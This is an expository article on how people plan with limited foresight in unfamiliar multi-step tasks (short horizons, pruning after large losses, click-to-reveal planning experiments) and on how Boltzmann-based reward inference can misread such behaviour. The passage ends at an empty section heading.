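# How people plan in unfamiliar sequential tasks, and how reward inference misreads them

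## Planning with limited thought, and reading preferences from behaviour

Planning means choosing what to do now by working out what it will lead to later. Psychologists who study planning in mazes, games and other multi-step tasks mostly find that people work out only part of what lies ahead. In reward inference, also known as inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes what a person does and estimates what she wants. That estimate depends on an assumption about how she plans.

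A woman stands at the entrance of a maze she has never walked before, holding a map that shows two prizes. The game ends when she reaches either one. The small prize, worth 2 points, is two steps away. The large one, worth 10 points, is eight steps away in the other direction, behind several turns. She walks to the small prize. She may have preferred it, because she was in a hurry or had no use for the large one, or she may have wanted the large one and never traced the route to it. An observer would see the same two steps either way, but anyone who wants to help her needs to know the reason, because telling her the route would help only if she wanted the large prize.

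### Sequential tasks in formal terms

The maze is a sequential task, meaning that each choice changes which choices and rewards come later. Such tasks are standardly described as Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP's states are the situations a person can be in, each described fully enough to predict what may follow. In the maze, the cell where she stands is enough, because walls and prizes do not move. The actions are the moves open to her in a state. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action, and a reward function gives the worth of each outcome to her. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value a reward keeps for each step she has to wait. An MDP can also describe golf, as Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) do in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. Their state consists of the current hole, the score, the stroke number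 and the position of the ball. An action is a club and a type of shot, and each shot carries a one-point penalty.

A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the action a person takes there or the probability of each action. To compare actions she needs more than their immediate rewards, since a step that earns nothing may be the first step towards the large prize. The long-run action value, or Q-value, does this accounting. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. If the policy is the best one available, the values satisfy a recursion that bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

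Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′) ]

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a

The sum runs over every possible next state s′, P is the transition probability, and r is the reward for that step. The value of an action is therefore its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, assuming the person acts as well as possible from there. Someone who knew these Q-values would not need to think about the future, because she could just take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

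### Why nobody plans everything

The values are hard to get. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a February 2026 review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, starts from the size of the decision tree, the branching diagram of everything a person might do. With K options at each of N steps, there are K to the power N sequences. Two options over three steps give 8 sequences, which most people can run through in their heads. Four directions over twenty steps give about 1.1 trillion, which would take some 35 years to check at a thousand per second.

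Bellman's recursion avoids much of this work, because many routes pass through the same cell and the value of a cell needs computing only once. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, ran simulated planners in small random worlds with 10 states and 2 actions. Such a world has over a billion possible sequences of 30 actions, but one round of the recursion covers just 20 pairs of state and action. The recursion requires a table with a value for every state and many passes through it, which suits a computer better than a person's working memory. In board games, even the table becomes unmanageably large. Four-in-a-row, a relative of tic-tac-toe played on a 4-by-9 board, has more than 10 to the power 16 unfinished positions.

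Economists had long written as if people solved such problems anyway. Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1953) set out instead to describe rational choice by organisms with limited computational ability, and its later version proposed replacing the "global rationality" of economic man with behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. This idea is called bounded rationality. Simon called much of the resulting behaviour satisficing, which means taking an option that is good enough without searching for the best. Resource-rational theories go further and describe the best trade-off between the quality of a decision and the effort of thinking about it. *More Than Irrational* (2025) belongs to a neighbouring tradition, computational rationality, which treats irrational behaviour as the result of using rational methods with limited resources.

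People have several ways to save effort when planning, most of which reduce how much of the decision tree they search. With a short planning horizon, the woman in the maze looks a fixed number of steps ahead and ignores anything beyond. If she can move in four directions at each step, looking four steps ahead leaves 256 sequences, compared with about a trillion for twenty steps. With pruning, she discards a whole branch without evaluating what lies beyond it. Heuristic evaluation estimates the value of the part she has not searched. For example, a player who has looked a few moves ahead judges the resulting board by its visible patterns. The four-in-a-row model that Kuperwajs and colleagues describe does this with a weighted sum of such features.

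A simplified map saves effort before any search begins. The woman may leave out walls that seem irrelevant, or split the journey into stages. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of crossing a city. People choose between walking, a taxi and public transport, and never compare all the paths they could take through the streets. The simplification usually works well, but it fails when the best plan includes something the person left off the map.

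The remaining way to save thought is habit, which relies on a record of what was rewarded before instead of looking ahead. Psychologists often separate it from planning with the two-step task, in which participants make two binary choices in a row. Each option in the first choice usually leads to one particular pair of options and occasionally to another, and the second choice pays money with a probability that drifts over time. When a rare transition leads to a reward, a person acting from habit repeats her first choice because a reward followed it, while a planner tends to switch because the other first choice leads more reliably to the pair where the money was. The original study of the task found a mixture of both. But Kuperwajs and colleagues report that this interpretation is disputed, since some researchers argue that a sophisticated form of habit can look like planning, and others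 that planning with a wrong picture of the task can look like habit.

People can also combine these ways of saving thought, as in a scheme called plan-until-habit, where a person searches forward to some depth and then uses habitual values to estimate what comes after. Habitual values depend on experience, so they are little help until she has been in the same state or a similar one. A new task is therefore a good place to watch people plan, because planning can find a good action even in a state she has never met.

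In these experiments, a "novel" task has new rules or a new layout, and participants get little or no practice, but the kind of task is often familiar. Someone who has never seen a particular maze has seen other mazes, and a newcomer to four-in-a-row probably knows tic-tac-toe. They therefore bring rules of thumb, such as heading towards the goal or blocking an opponent's row. Kuperwajs and colleagues add that most laboratory tasks take little time to learn and are not intrinsically motivating. People may well look further ahead when they choose a job than when they play for a few coins, so the planning depth measured in one experiment is not a fixed property of a person.

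### A short horizon and steep discounting

"Myopic" can describe a person with a short horizon, who ignores rewards beyond a certain step, or a person who discounts steeply, who considers distant rewards but gives them less weight. Chan and colleagues model both as changes to a calculation that computes the values in Bellman's recursion round by round. The calculation starts with a value of zero for every state, V₀(s) = 0, and each round adds one more step of foresight.

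The planner with a horizon of h steps stops after h rounds and leaves the discount factor as it was:

Vₕ(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · Vₕ₋₁(s′) ]

The steep discounter carries on until the values settle, but with a smaller factor γ′ in place of γ:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ′ · V(s′) ]

With γ close to 1 (Chan and colleagues use 0.99 in their random worlds), rewards within the horizon count almost equally and later rewards don't count at all. With the smaller discount factor, each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion, so the weight shrinks but never reaches zero.

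A limited horizon and discounting can both explain the choice in the maze. If the woman at the entrance looks only four steps ahead, the large prize at step eight is worth nothing to her, and she takes the small one. If she sees the whole map but has a discount factor of 0.7, the small prize is worth 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 to her and the large one 10 × 0.7⁷, or about 0.8, so she again takes the small one. The two accounts predict different choices once the large prize exceeds 17 points. The discounter would then choose it, while the woman with the four-step horizon would ignore it however large it was, unless someone first led her four steps down the right corridor. A horizon of one step and a discount factor of zero have the same effect, because both leave only the immediate reward.

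People fit neither formula exactly. Skalse and Abate cite a large behavioural literature in which hyperbolic discounting describes people better. In hyperbolic discounting, the weight on a reward falls steeply over the near future and more gently over the far future. Someone who discounts like this may plan to hold out for the large prize, then change her mind when the small one is within reach. People may also look ahead on one decision and not on the next. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) allow for this in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, which models language-model agents playing games about shared resources. Besides a discount factor, they fit a separate probability that the agent considers only one step on a given decision, since a fixed discount factor alone cannot produce this switching.

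### Inferring a reward function with Bayes' rule

Reward inference begins with behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it. There is rarely a single answer. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a conference paper of 2007, show a task with four states in which one and the same policy makes sense under at least three reward functions, each with its high reward in a different state. They therefore give every candidate reward function R a probability, by Bayes' rule:

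P(R | behaviour) = P(behaviour | R) · P(R) / P(behaviour)

The prior, P(R), is what the observer believed about the reward function before watching. In a maze, the observer might expect most cells to be worth nothing and a few to be worth a lot. The likelihood, P(behaviour | R), is the probability that a person with reward function R would make the observed moves. The denominator is the same for every candidate reward function and only makes the probabilities add up to one.

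The likelihood contains all the assumptions about how the person thinks. Calculating how probable a move is under R requires a planner, a procedure that turns a reward function into behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person tries to maximise her total reward and that her policy stays the same throughout, which lets them multiply the probabilities of her moves to get the probability of the whole path. A fixed policy is a reasonable assumption for an expert, but it fits a novel task poorly because people learn from one attempt to the next.

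People make inferences of this kind about each other all the time, and Baker and colleagues tested whether Bayes' rule describes them. In one experiment, 16 participants watched a dot move through a maze, 17 squares wide and 9 high, that contained three possible goals, A, B and C. The film paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In some versions, the wall in the middle had a gap. If the dot went around the wall instead of through the gap, participants soon lowered their rating for goal B, apparently because anyone heading there would have taken the shortcut. The model's probability for B fell too. The inference is sensible, but it holds only if the walker had noticed the gap. The model assumes this, because its walker knows the whole maze.

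### The Boltzmann model of choice

To calculate a likelihood, most work on reward inference uses some form of the Boltzmann-rational planner. Chan and colleagues call it the most popular stochastic model in the field. It gives each action the probability

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all actions a′ available in state s, and Q is the true long-run value under the person's reward function. The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, whatever it is worth. As β grows, the choices concentrate on the action with the highest value, and in the limit the person is optimal.

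If β is 1 and one of two actions is worth 1 point more than the other, the formula predicts that a person will pick the worse one about 27 per cent of the time. With a gap of 3 points, this falls to about 5 per cent, and with a gap of 10 points, to fewer than one choice in twenty thousand. Only the product of β and the gap matters, so doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, and β can be interpreted only if the scale of the rewards is known.

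The Boltzmann model is popular partly because it is convenient. If an observer assumes that a person plans optimally, any mistake has probability zero, so a single wrong turn rules out the person's true reward function. The Boltzmann model gives every action some probability, and it can be used directly as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. Ramachandran and Amir, who use a different letter for the coefficient β, interpret it as the observer's confidence in the person's ability to choose well. The model also has a theoretical argument behind it, which Cundy and Filan take from Ortega and Braun. If someone starts out indifferent between her actions and can spend only a limited amount of energy, set by β, on finding out which are good, her best policy has the Boltzmann form.

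Developers of language models still routinely use the formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare two answers and a program estimates a reward from their choices. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) treats it as the standard model of human decisions in that setting. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), which deals with robots that learn a task from a few demonstrations, uses one Boltzmann distribution for the demonstrator's choice of strategy and another for errors in carrying it out.

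The convenient Boltzmann model makes a strong claim about human error, that mistakes are random and become rarer as their consequences get worse. Skalse and Abate therefore describe it as a form of noisy optimality. It assumes that a person knows the exact value of every action, including its distant consequences, and errs only when choosing. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Boltzmann rationality does not capture bounded rationality, because a perfectly Boltzmann-rational agent needs perfect estimates of the action values. The energy argument does not solve this problem, because the formula it produces still uses the true values, which someone who looks only four steps ahead does not have.

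The woman with the four-step horizon makes a different sort of mistake. If she starts at the same entrance ten times without learning, she will take the small prize every time. She will still take it if the large prize is raised from 10 points to 100, although the Boltzmann formula makes this error far less likely when the prize is larger. A program that assumes Boltzmann choice cannot easily explain such consistent behaviour as noise, so it will tend to infer that she does not much want the large prize.

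A lower β partly solves this problem, because it makes any mistake more probable. But Baker and colleagues point out that in the simplest version of their model, where the walker has one fixed goal, only a low β can explain a detour, and a low β fits most paths moderately well and none of them closely. Their richer versions let the walker change goals on the way or visit a subgoal first, and the version with changing goals matched people's ratings best in the experiment with the dot. These versions explain a detour by giving the walker more goals, and no version includes a walker who wants one thing and plans badly for it.

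Some evidence suggests that people economise in the way the formula leaves out. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a fast-paced task in which participants traced the most rewarding path through a lattice of disks as it scrolled down a touchscreen. The participants preferred to look less far ahead, or to revise their plan less often, rather than calculate less precisely. One task under time pressure doesn't establish how people plan in general, but looking less far ahead produces systematic errors rather than random ones.

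Whether this spoils the inference depends on how far the person falls short. Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on two simulated agents, one of which maximised its reward over a fixed number of steps. The method recovered the rewards better than an earlier algorithm that did not allow for mistakes. But the number of steps was only slightly below the full horizon of the task, so the result is evidence that the method tolerates mild short-sightedness, not that it would work for the woman in the maze. Skalse and Abate, however, find that even a small mistake about a person's discount factor can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function.

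Cundy and Filan illustrate such an error with the traveller in the city. She takes a taxi because taxis have served her well, and she never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which would have been faster. An observer who assumes that she considered the bicycle may conclude that she enjoys taxis. Abels and colleagues raise the same worry about language-model agents, whose limited planning can be mistaken for selfishness. An agent that takes too much from a shared stock may give no weight to the others' interests, or it may not have planned far enough ahead to predict that the stock would run out.

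## The six-state task: people stop looking past a large loss

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) built a task to test whether people drop a branch of the decision tree as soon as it starts with a large loss, without looking at what follows, and whether they still do so when it costs them money.

Their 46 volunteers saw six boxes on a screen, one for each state. From every state, two keys led to two other states, always the same two, and each move won or lost a fixed number of points, worth a penny each. A move could gain 140 or 20 points, lose 20, or incur a large loss. The large loss was 70 points for 15 participants, 100 for 16 and 140 for 15, and nothing else differed between the groups. At the start of each round, the computer put the participant in a random state and told her how many moves to make, from 2 to 8. Her goal was to get the highest total over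 those moves. In half of the rounds, she had to enter the last two to four moves all at once, without seeing any results in between.

The task was new to the participants, but they were well prepared. They first learned where the keys led, and could start only when they reached a given target in nine out of ten attempts. They then played 24 rounds to learn the gains and losses, and the analysis covers the 24 rounds after that. Plus and minus signs under each box showed which outcomes were available from that state.

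### Eight sequences from state 3

A participant in the 140 group who is in state 3 with three moves left has eight possible sequences. Four begin with the move to state 6, which brings the large loss. The best of these continues to state 1 and then state 2, for a total of −140 − 20 + 140 = −20. If she returns from state 6 to state 3 instead, she ends up with −140 or −260, depending on her last move. The other four sequences begin with the move to state 4, which loses 20 points. The best of these continues to state 2 and back to state 3, for −20 + 20 − 20 = −20. All the remaining sequences do worse, so the best route through the large loss ties with the best route that avoids it.

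To find this out by brute force, she has to evaluate 14 moves: two at the first step, four at the second and eight at the third. If she stops thinking about state 6 as soon as she notices the 140-point loss, she skips six of the 14, and the route she still considers is as good as the one she dropped. Huys and colleagues chose the outcomes in the 140 group so that, whatever the starting state and the number of moves, some sequence without a large loss is as good as the best sequence with one.

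With a smaller loss, the routes are no longer tied. The large gain after the loss is still 140 points, so the route through state 6 becomes the better one. A participant who never looks past the loss misses this route.

| Large loss | Through the loss (3, 6, 1, 2) | Around the loss (3, 4, 2, 3) | Cost of pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | −20 | −20 | 0 |
| 100 | +20 | −20 | 40 |
| 70 | +50 | −20 | 70 |

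Pruning therefore does the most harm when the large loss is smallest. If people pruned only when it was harmless, the 70 group would have pruned least.

### Four models of the same choices

Huys and colleagues fitted a series of models to people's choices. Each model adds one way in which people might fall short of full planning. All the models use the Boltzmann model's exponential formula to turn values into choice probabilities, but they use different values, which need not be the true ones.

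The simplest model, full look-ahead, searches the tree to the end, up to 256 sequences for eight moves, to find each move's true long-run value. Participants chose the higher-value move 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so they clearly understood the task and planned to some extent.

The next model adds a general tendency to give up. At each step, the planner stops with a fixed probability and counts everything beyond that point as zero. There are far too many ways of cutting the tree to average over them all exactly, so the researchers approximated the average by multiplying the value of the future, at each step, by the probability that the search continues. In practice, the model therefore discounts future rewards steeply. It described the choices better than full look-ahead did, even after a penalty for the extra parameter, and far better than a model of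 pure habit.

The third model tests for pruning. It has one stopping probability after a large loss, L, and another after any other move, G:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1 − L) · [largest Q(s′, a′)], if the move brings the large loss

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1 − G) · [largest Q(s′, a′)], after any other move

Apart from the stopping probabilities, this is Bellman's recursion for moves whose results are certain. A large loss always counts in full, and only the outcomes after it get less weight. If L and G are equal, the model reduces to one with only a general tendency to give up. If L is 1, the planner never looks past a large loss. The model with two probabilities fitted better, and L was estimated to be higher than G in 40 of the 46 participants.

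Pruning could not explain one common mistake. From state 6, a participant can lose 20 points by moving to state 1 and then gain 140 on the next move. With at least two moves left, people did this more than 90 per cent of the time. With only one move left, they can't collect the 140, and the best choice is to go to state 3 for a gain of 20. Yet people still went to state 1 about 40 per cent of the time. There is nothing to prune on the last move, so the fourth model adds a learned attraction to each state, which is a running average of what the participant had earned from there in the past, regardless of how many moves remained. This model predicted 91 per cent of choices and had the best score after the penalty for complexity. However, the researchers fitted its parameters to the same choices it was predicting, so the 91 per cent measures fit and is weak evidence of how well the model would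 predict new rounds.

### Pruning when it costs money

At first sight, people in the 70 group seemed to adjust. They took the large loss more readily than people in the 140 group when the best sequence required it, as if they pruned less when pruning was expensive. But the equation produces this difference without any adjustment. Suppose a participant stops after two in five large losses (L = 0.4) and after one in five other moves (G = 0.2). In state 6, with two moves left, she values the continuation at −20 + 0.8 × 140 = 92 points. She therefore values the move from state 3 to state 6 as follows:

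- 70 group: −70 + 0.6 × 92 = −14.8
- 100 group: −100 + 0.6 × 92 = −44.8
- 140 group: −140 + 0.6 × 92 = −84.8

She values the route around the loss at −16.8 in every group. With identical stopping probabilities, she takes the loss in the 70 group by a narrow margin and avoids it in the other two. In the 100 group, avoiding it leaves her 40 points worse off.

The fitted models support the same conclusion. Letting each group have its own typical parameters did not improve the account of the data, and the tendency to stop looking past a large loss did not differ detectably between the groups. On rounds where the best sequence included a large loss, the 70 group gave up the most income. Huys and colleagues concluded that pruning is a reflex and called it Pavlovian, psychologists' term for a response that an event triggers regardless of its consequences. For example, pigeons will keep pecking at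 a light that signals food even when every peck cancels the food.

With about 15 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference in pruning, so the finding rules out only a large adjustment. Participants who avoid looking past losses also have little chance to discover how much they lose by doing so. Pruning could still be a reasonable way to save effort overall, depending on how much effort looking ahead takes, which this task does not measure.

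Later work supports the claim that pruning loses people points. Lavalley, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Mechanisms Underlying Multi-Step Planning Deficits in Methamphetamine Use Disorder*, gave the 70-point version to 49 healthy people and 40 people in treatment for methamphetamine use. A model with pruning again outperformed one without it, and participants who pruned more won fewer points. The study also gives some evidence against a simpler explanation, that people had forgotten what lay behind the large losses. In a memory test after the task, healthy participants answered 96 per cent of the questions about moves and outcomes correctly. The patients remembered less and pruned more, and the difference in pruning remained after the researchers adjusted for memory.

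The effect of the loss's depth in the tree is harder to explain. In the 70 group, people starting from state 3 with three moves often went through the large loss to reach the gain. When the same three-move tree formed the end of a five-move sequence from state 1, they tended to avoid the loss. Huys and colleagues show that constant stopping probabilities can make a planner prefer a sequence with an early loss to an equally good one with a later loss. That explains part of the pattern, but in their model the value of a move depends on how many moves are left and not on what came before. Pruning alone therefore doesn't explain why people treated the same three-move tree differently when two other moves came before it.

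### Disliking the loss or not looking past it

People may avoid large losses because of loss aversion, the standard finding in behavioural economics that people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. A loss-averse participant could examine the whole tree and still turn down a sequence that ends in a net gain.

Huys and colleagues illustrate the problem with a sequence that brings −20, then −100, then +140, for a total of 20 points. A participant who always stops planning at the large loss counts only the first two outcomes and values the sequence at −120. A participant who considers all three outcomes also values it at −120 if the loss of 100 feels to her like a loss of 240. Both will refuse the sequence. A Boltzmann observer assumes that the participant considered the 140 points, so it can explain the refusal only by inferring that the loss felt larger than it was.

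Changing the order of the outcomes distinguishes the pruner from the loss-averse participant. If the same outcomes come as +140, then −20, then −100, the large loss comes last, so the pruner has no later outcomes to ignore. The pruner now correctly totals the sequence at +20 and chooses it over an alternative worth nothing. The loss-averse participant still counts the loss of 100 as 240, values the sequence at −120, and refuses it. A larger prize would also distinguish them. If the 140 points after the loss in the original sequence became 280, the loss-averse participant would value the sequence at +20 and accept it, while the pruner would still refuse it without considering the larger prize.

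Someone who generally fails to look ahead should miss the gain of 140 points about as often when it follows a small loss as when it follows a large one. The moves from state 6 are evidence against such a general failure, since people readily accepted a loss of 20 points to reach the gain. But these moves don't distinguish pruning from loss aversion, because a loss of 20 may also be too small to deter a loss-averse person.

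The task varied the position of the losses but always kept the large gain at 140, so the evidence for pruning comes from the order and distance of the outcomes. Huys and colleagues fitted models in which each of the four outcomes could have any weight, so a participant could even be attracted to losses. Free weights alone explained the choices poorly, and adding a separate probability of stopping after large losses improved the model. Adding free weights to the best model did not improve it enough to justify the extra parameters. Participants weighed the large loss about 1.4 times as heavily as the large gain, but this did not account for their pruning. Huys and colleagues called the evidence for pruning beyond loss aversion decisive.

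Ten years later, a team with several of the same members was more cautious about part of this. Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, ran the 140-point version with 30 depressed and 31 healthy people. They found clear pruning in both groups, but the large gain weighed about three times as much as the large loss. The best model had free weights for the outcomes and no learned attraction, the reverse of the 2012 result. The same model was also the best in a brain-imaging study by Lally, Huys and colleagues (2017), *The Neural Basis of Aversive Pavlovian Guidance during Planning*. When Faulkner and colleagues used a model that assumed full look-ahead instead of pruning, participants appeared more sensitive to the large loss and less sensitive to the large gain. The researchers describe pruning and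 risk seeking as "rather entangled" in this task and recommend measuring risk seeking separately.

The extra tendency to stop planning at a large loss has therefore held up across samples, but estimates of how much people mind the loss have differed. We can't tell how much someone minds a loss just from knowing that she stops planning there. An experiment that varied the reward available after the loss would be a stronger test than any of these comparisons between models.

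The 2012 study also reported that volunteers with more symptoms of low mood, all too mild for a diagnosis, pruned more after large losses. Later work did not reproduce this link, and Faulkner and colleagues found no difference in pruning between depressed and healthy people.

### Ignoring what is unlikely

In the six-state task, each move always has the same result. When a move can have several outcomes, the decision tree grows faster, and people have another reason to drop a branch, its low probability. Sass, Gönner and colleagues (2025), in *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting*, tested this with 57 adults aged 18 to 35 and 50 aged 65 to 75. Participants steered a spaceship among six planets that added or used up fuel. Each round had three steps and a new arrangement of planets. Participants could *move* to the next planet, which always worked,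 or *jump* to a more distant one. In some rounds, a jump reached its target 90 per cent of the time and each of the target's two neighbours 5 per cent of the time. In the others, the chances were 50, 25 and 25 per cent. Participants learned these odds through practice.

A full planner has to consider four outcomes at each step, one for the move and three for the jump, which makes 64 branches over three steps. A planner who assumes that a jump always reaches its target has only 8 branches to consider. In simulations, a planner who did this lost nothing in the 90 per cent rounds and achieved 89 per cent of the best performance in the 50 per cent rounds.

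The researchers compared models of full planning and pruned planning, each with and without probability discounting, the tendency to value a reward less because it is uncertain. Both pruning models clearly outperformed both full-planning models, and the results looked similar in the two age groups. This is good evidence that people ignored unlikely outcomes when planning. But pruning reduced their reward only slightly here, so the study cannot show whether people would keep pruning when it loses them a lot, as they did in the six-state task. Sass and colleagues propose an experiment to test this.

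The case for probability discounting is weaker. After the penalty for complexity, the pruning models with and without it were about equally good, with a slight preference for the one that included it. That model multiplies the value of a jump by

1 / (1 + κ · odds against reaching the target)

where a larger κ means heavier discounting. The average κ was about 3 in the younger group and 16 in the older. A prize of 100 points at the end of a 90 per cent jump would then be worth about 75 to a typical younger participant and 36 to an older one. Some of this may not be a bias at all. At κ = 1 the factor equals the probability of reaching the target, so a κ of that size would only put back the odds that the pruning model leaves out. Both averages are well above 1, however.

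People pruned, and they also planned fewer than three steps ahead. Before their first action, younger adults considered about 2.2 of the three steps and older adults about 1.5. Older adults also chose more erratically and earned less. The models fitted older adults' choices less well, and Sass and colleagues acknowledge that some older adults may have planned in a way that none of the four models describes.

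## The click-to-reveal task: planning as a trade between reward and effort

In the experiments with boxes and planets, researchers saw only what people chose and had to infer how they had planned, even though many ways of planning lead to the same choice. Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues therefore built a task in which people have to show what they are considering (*Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, 2022). In its basic version, a participant has only eight routes to choose from but can examine the possible outcomes in more than 2.7 billion different orders.

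A cartoon spider sits in a web with 16 other places. The participant moves it three times and collects the points at each place it reaches. She has four options for the first move, one for the second and two for the third. Each place is worth −10, −5, +5 or +10 points with equal probability, but the points are hidden. She can click on a place to reveal its points, but then has to wait three seconds before she can click again. She can click only on places next to the start or next to one she has already revealed. Once she moves the spider, she can't reveal any more places.

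Each click stands for one step of thought, in which a person imagines a future situation and judges how good it would be. The wait stands for the effort of thinking. The method extends Mouselab, an older technique in which people click to reveal the payoffs of gambles. *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies* (2021) explains that Mouselab could not be used to study planning because choosing one gamble has no effect on later ones.

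### The value of a computation

The participant has to decide where to move the spider, and before that, what to find out. Finding out is itself a sequential task, since the result of one click affects which click is worth making next. Callaway and colleagues describe it as a second Markov decision process, called a metalevel MDP. Its states are the possible states of her knowledge. Its actions are computations, which here means clicks, plus the action of stopping. Each click costs an amount λ. When she stops, she takes the path that looks best, counting any place she has not revealed at its average value. The best planning strategy maximises the expected value of

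(value of the chosen path) − λ · (number of clicks)

This is the resource-rational idea in exact form. It also gives each click a value of its own, the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017), which credits the concept to the computer scientists Russell and Wefald, defines it as the expected improvement in the decision from making this computation and continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computations involved:

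VOC(b, c) = Q(b, c) − Q(b, stop)

Here b is what the participant knows, c is a click, and Q is the click's long-run value, computed by applying Bellman's recursion to steps of thought instead of moves. She should stop clicking when no click has a positive value.

Suppose one path is worth 2 points and another is worth a hidden amount, either +10 or −10 at even odds. Without clicking, a person takes the first path and gets 2 points. If she clicks, half the time she finds +10 and takes the second path, and half the time she finds −10 and takes the first. She gets 6 points on average, 4 more than without clicking. If the click costs 1 point, its value is 3, so she should click. Now suppose the hidden amount is +2 or −2. The second path can at best equal the first, so she gets 2 points whatever she finds. The click gains nothing and still costs 1 point, so its value is −1.

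A click is worth making only if it could change her choice, which depends on how far the best path is ahead of the others. If the first path were worth 8 instead of 2, revealing the +10 or −10 would gain her an average of only 1 point, which is what she loses by clicking.

The definition includes later clicks because some clicks are useful only in combination. Suppose the leading path is worth 10 points, and the other has two hidden amounts, each equally likely to be +10 or −10. One click can at best raise the second path's expected value to 10, so on its own it gains nothing. But if it shows +10, a second click has an even chance of showing another +10, which makes the path worth 20. Clicking once, and again only after a +10, gains 2.5 points on average and costs 1.5. A myopic planner, who judges each click as if it were the last, would not make the first click.

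### Experiment 1: following the most promising path

Computer scientists have several standard orders for searching a decision tree. Breadth-first search examines everything one step away, then everything two steps away, and so on. Depth-first search follows one path to its end before starting another. Best-first search continues along whichever path looks most promising so far. Callaway and colleagues combined each of these orders with every subset of four shortcuts: stopping at a path that is good enough, stopping when the best path is far enough ahead of the next best, pruning poor paths, and searching only to a fixed depth. This gave them 48 heuristic models to compare with the optimal strategy, which they computed exactly.

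The analysis of the first experiment included 95 participants, who each played 25 rounds. The optimal strategy resembled best-first search, clicking on a path with the highest expected value 75 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the cost of a click. Participants clicked on such a path 81.5 per cent of the time, compared with 51.7 per cent for a model that clicked at random.

The optimal strategy stops planning mainly when the best path has a large lead over the next best, and to a lesser extent when the best path is good in itself. Participants responded to both, but the lead influenced them much less than it should have. In a regression that predicted when planning stopped, the lead had a weight of 1.7 for participants and 4.6 for the optimal strategy.

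A less obvious prediction was that people who click more should stray from best-first search more often, and they did. If clicking takes little effort, stopping early makes sense only once a plan is exceptionally good, and an unexplored path is more likely to provide one than a path already known to be fairly good. Random clicking would also produce some of this correlation, because all paths look equally good at the first click, but the correlation remained after the researchers accounted for this.

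Participants earned about 0.9 points per round less than the best possible score for the number of clicks they made, and 4.9 points more than random clicking would have earned. To compare the models, the researchers fitted each one to some of a person's rounds and measured how well it predicted the clicks in the others, using the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability the model gave to those clicks). The optimal model's total log-likelihood was more than 1,250 higher than that of any best-first model, but the results for individuals were close. The optimal model fitted 45 participants best, a best-first model 41, and other models 9. Because best-first search earns almost as much for the same effort in this web, the experiment shows that most people planned efficiently here but doesn't settle which rule they followed.

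An earlier version of the task shows more clearly how far people fall short of the optimal strategy. In *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* (2018), Callaway, Lieder and colleagues charged 1 point per click in a smaller web with six routes. The 51 participants in the analysis scored 6.5 points a round, about 70 per cent of what the optimal strategy earned. Given the places they had revealed, 98.6 per cent of their moves were the best available. Their losses came from their clicks, 45 per cent of which were suboptimal. Most of these mistakes were small, and people's clicks achieved 86.8 per cent of the highest possible value of computation. When people stopped clicking at the wrong time, it was usually too early. The optimal model predicted the clicks better than any of the alternative models, but it improved on random clicking by only about 11 per cent in log-likelihood, which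 left much of people's behaviour unexplained.

### Six environments, four search orders

A resource-rational planner should change her search order when the rewards are in different places, whereas someone with a habit of best-first search would use it everywhere. Experiment 2 tested this with 298 participants and a web of four separate five-step paths. The only decision was which path to take, and participants again had to click forwards from the start. Each person played in one of three environments. In one, rewards varied equally at every step. In the other two, most places were worth only +1 or −1, but one place on each path could be worth much more or much less.

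| Where large rewards can lie | Efficient search order | Model that predicted clicks best | Lead in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step of each path | Breadth-first | Optimal | 1,276 |
| Any step | Best-first | Best-first with a relative stopping rule | 2,150 |
| Last step of each path | Depth-first | Optimal | 606 |

In the environment with large rewards at the end, the last place on each path was worth +20 with a probability of two-thirds and −40 otherwise. The four places before it hardly mattered, and participants clicked through small losses to reach it. In all three environments, the most efficient of the standard search orders also best described what people did. But where rewards varied equally, a heuristic model predicted people's clicks considerably better than the optimal model did.

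In Experiment 3, 291 participants returned to the first web and could click on any place at any time. They could therefore search backward, examining the final places first and then working back towards the start. In an environment where the first step could gain or lose at most 2 points, the second at most 6 and the third at most 18, participants were most likely to click on a final place first. The 2018 study had found the same with even steeper differences between the steps. When large rewards lay at the end, 95 per cent of first clicks went to a final place, compared with 0.3 per cent when they lay at the beginning.

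People in these environments looked at the most distant outcomes first, because those outcomes mattered most. They had every opportunity to learn this: the instructions described the rewards, a quiz checked that they had understood, and each round gave immediate feedback. A person facing a real decision for the first time often has none of this. The results therefore show that people can look far ahead when they know that distant outcomes matter most, but not how people plan before they have learned this.

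### A preference for thinking forwards

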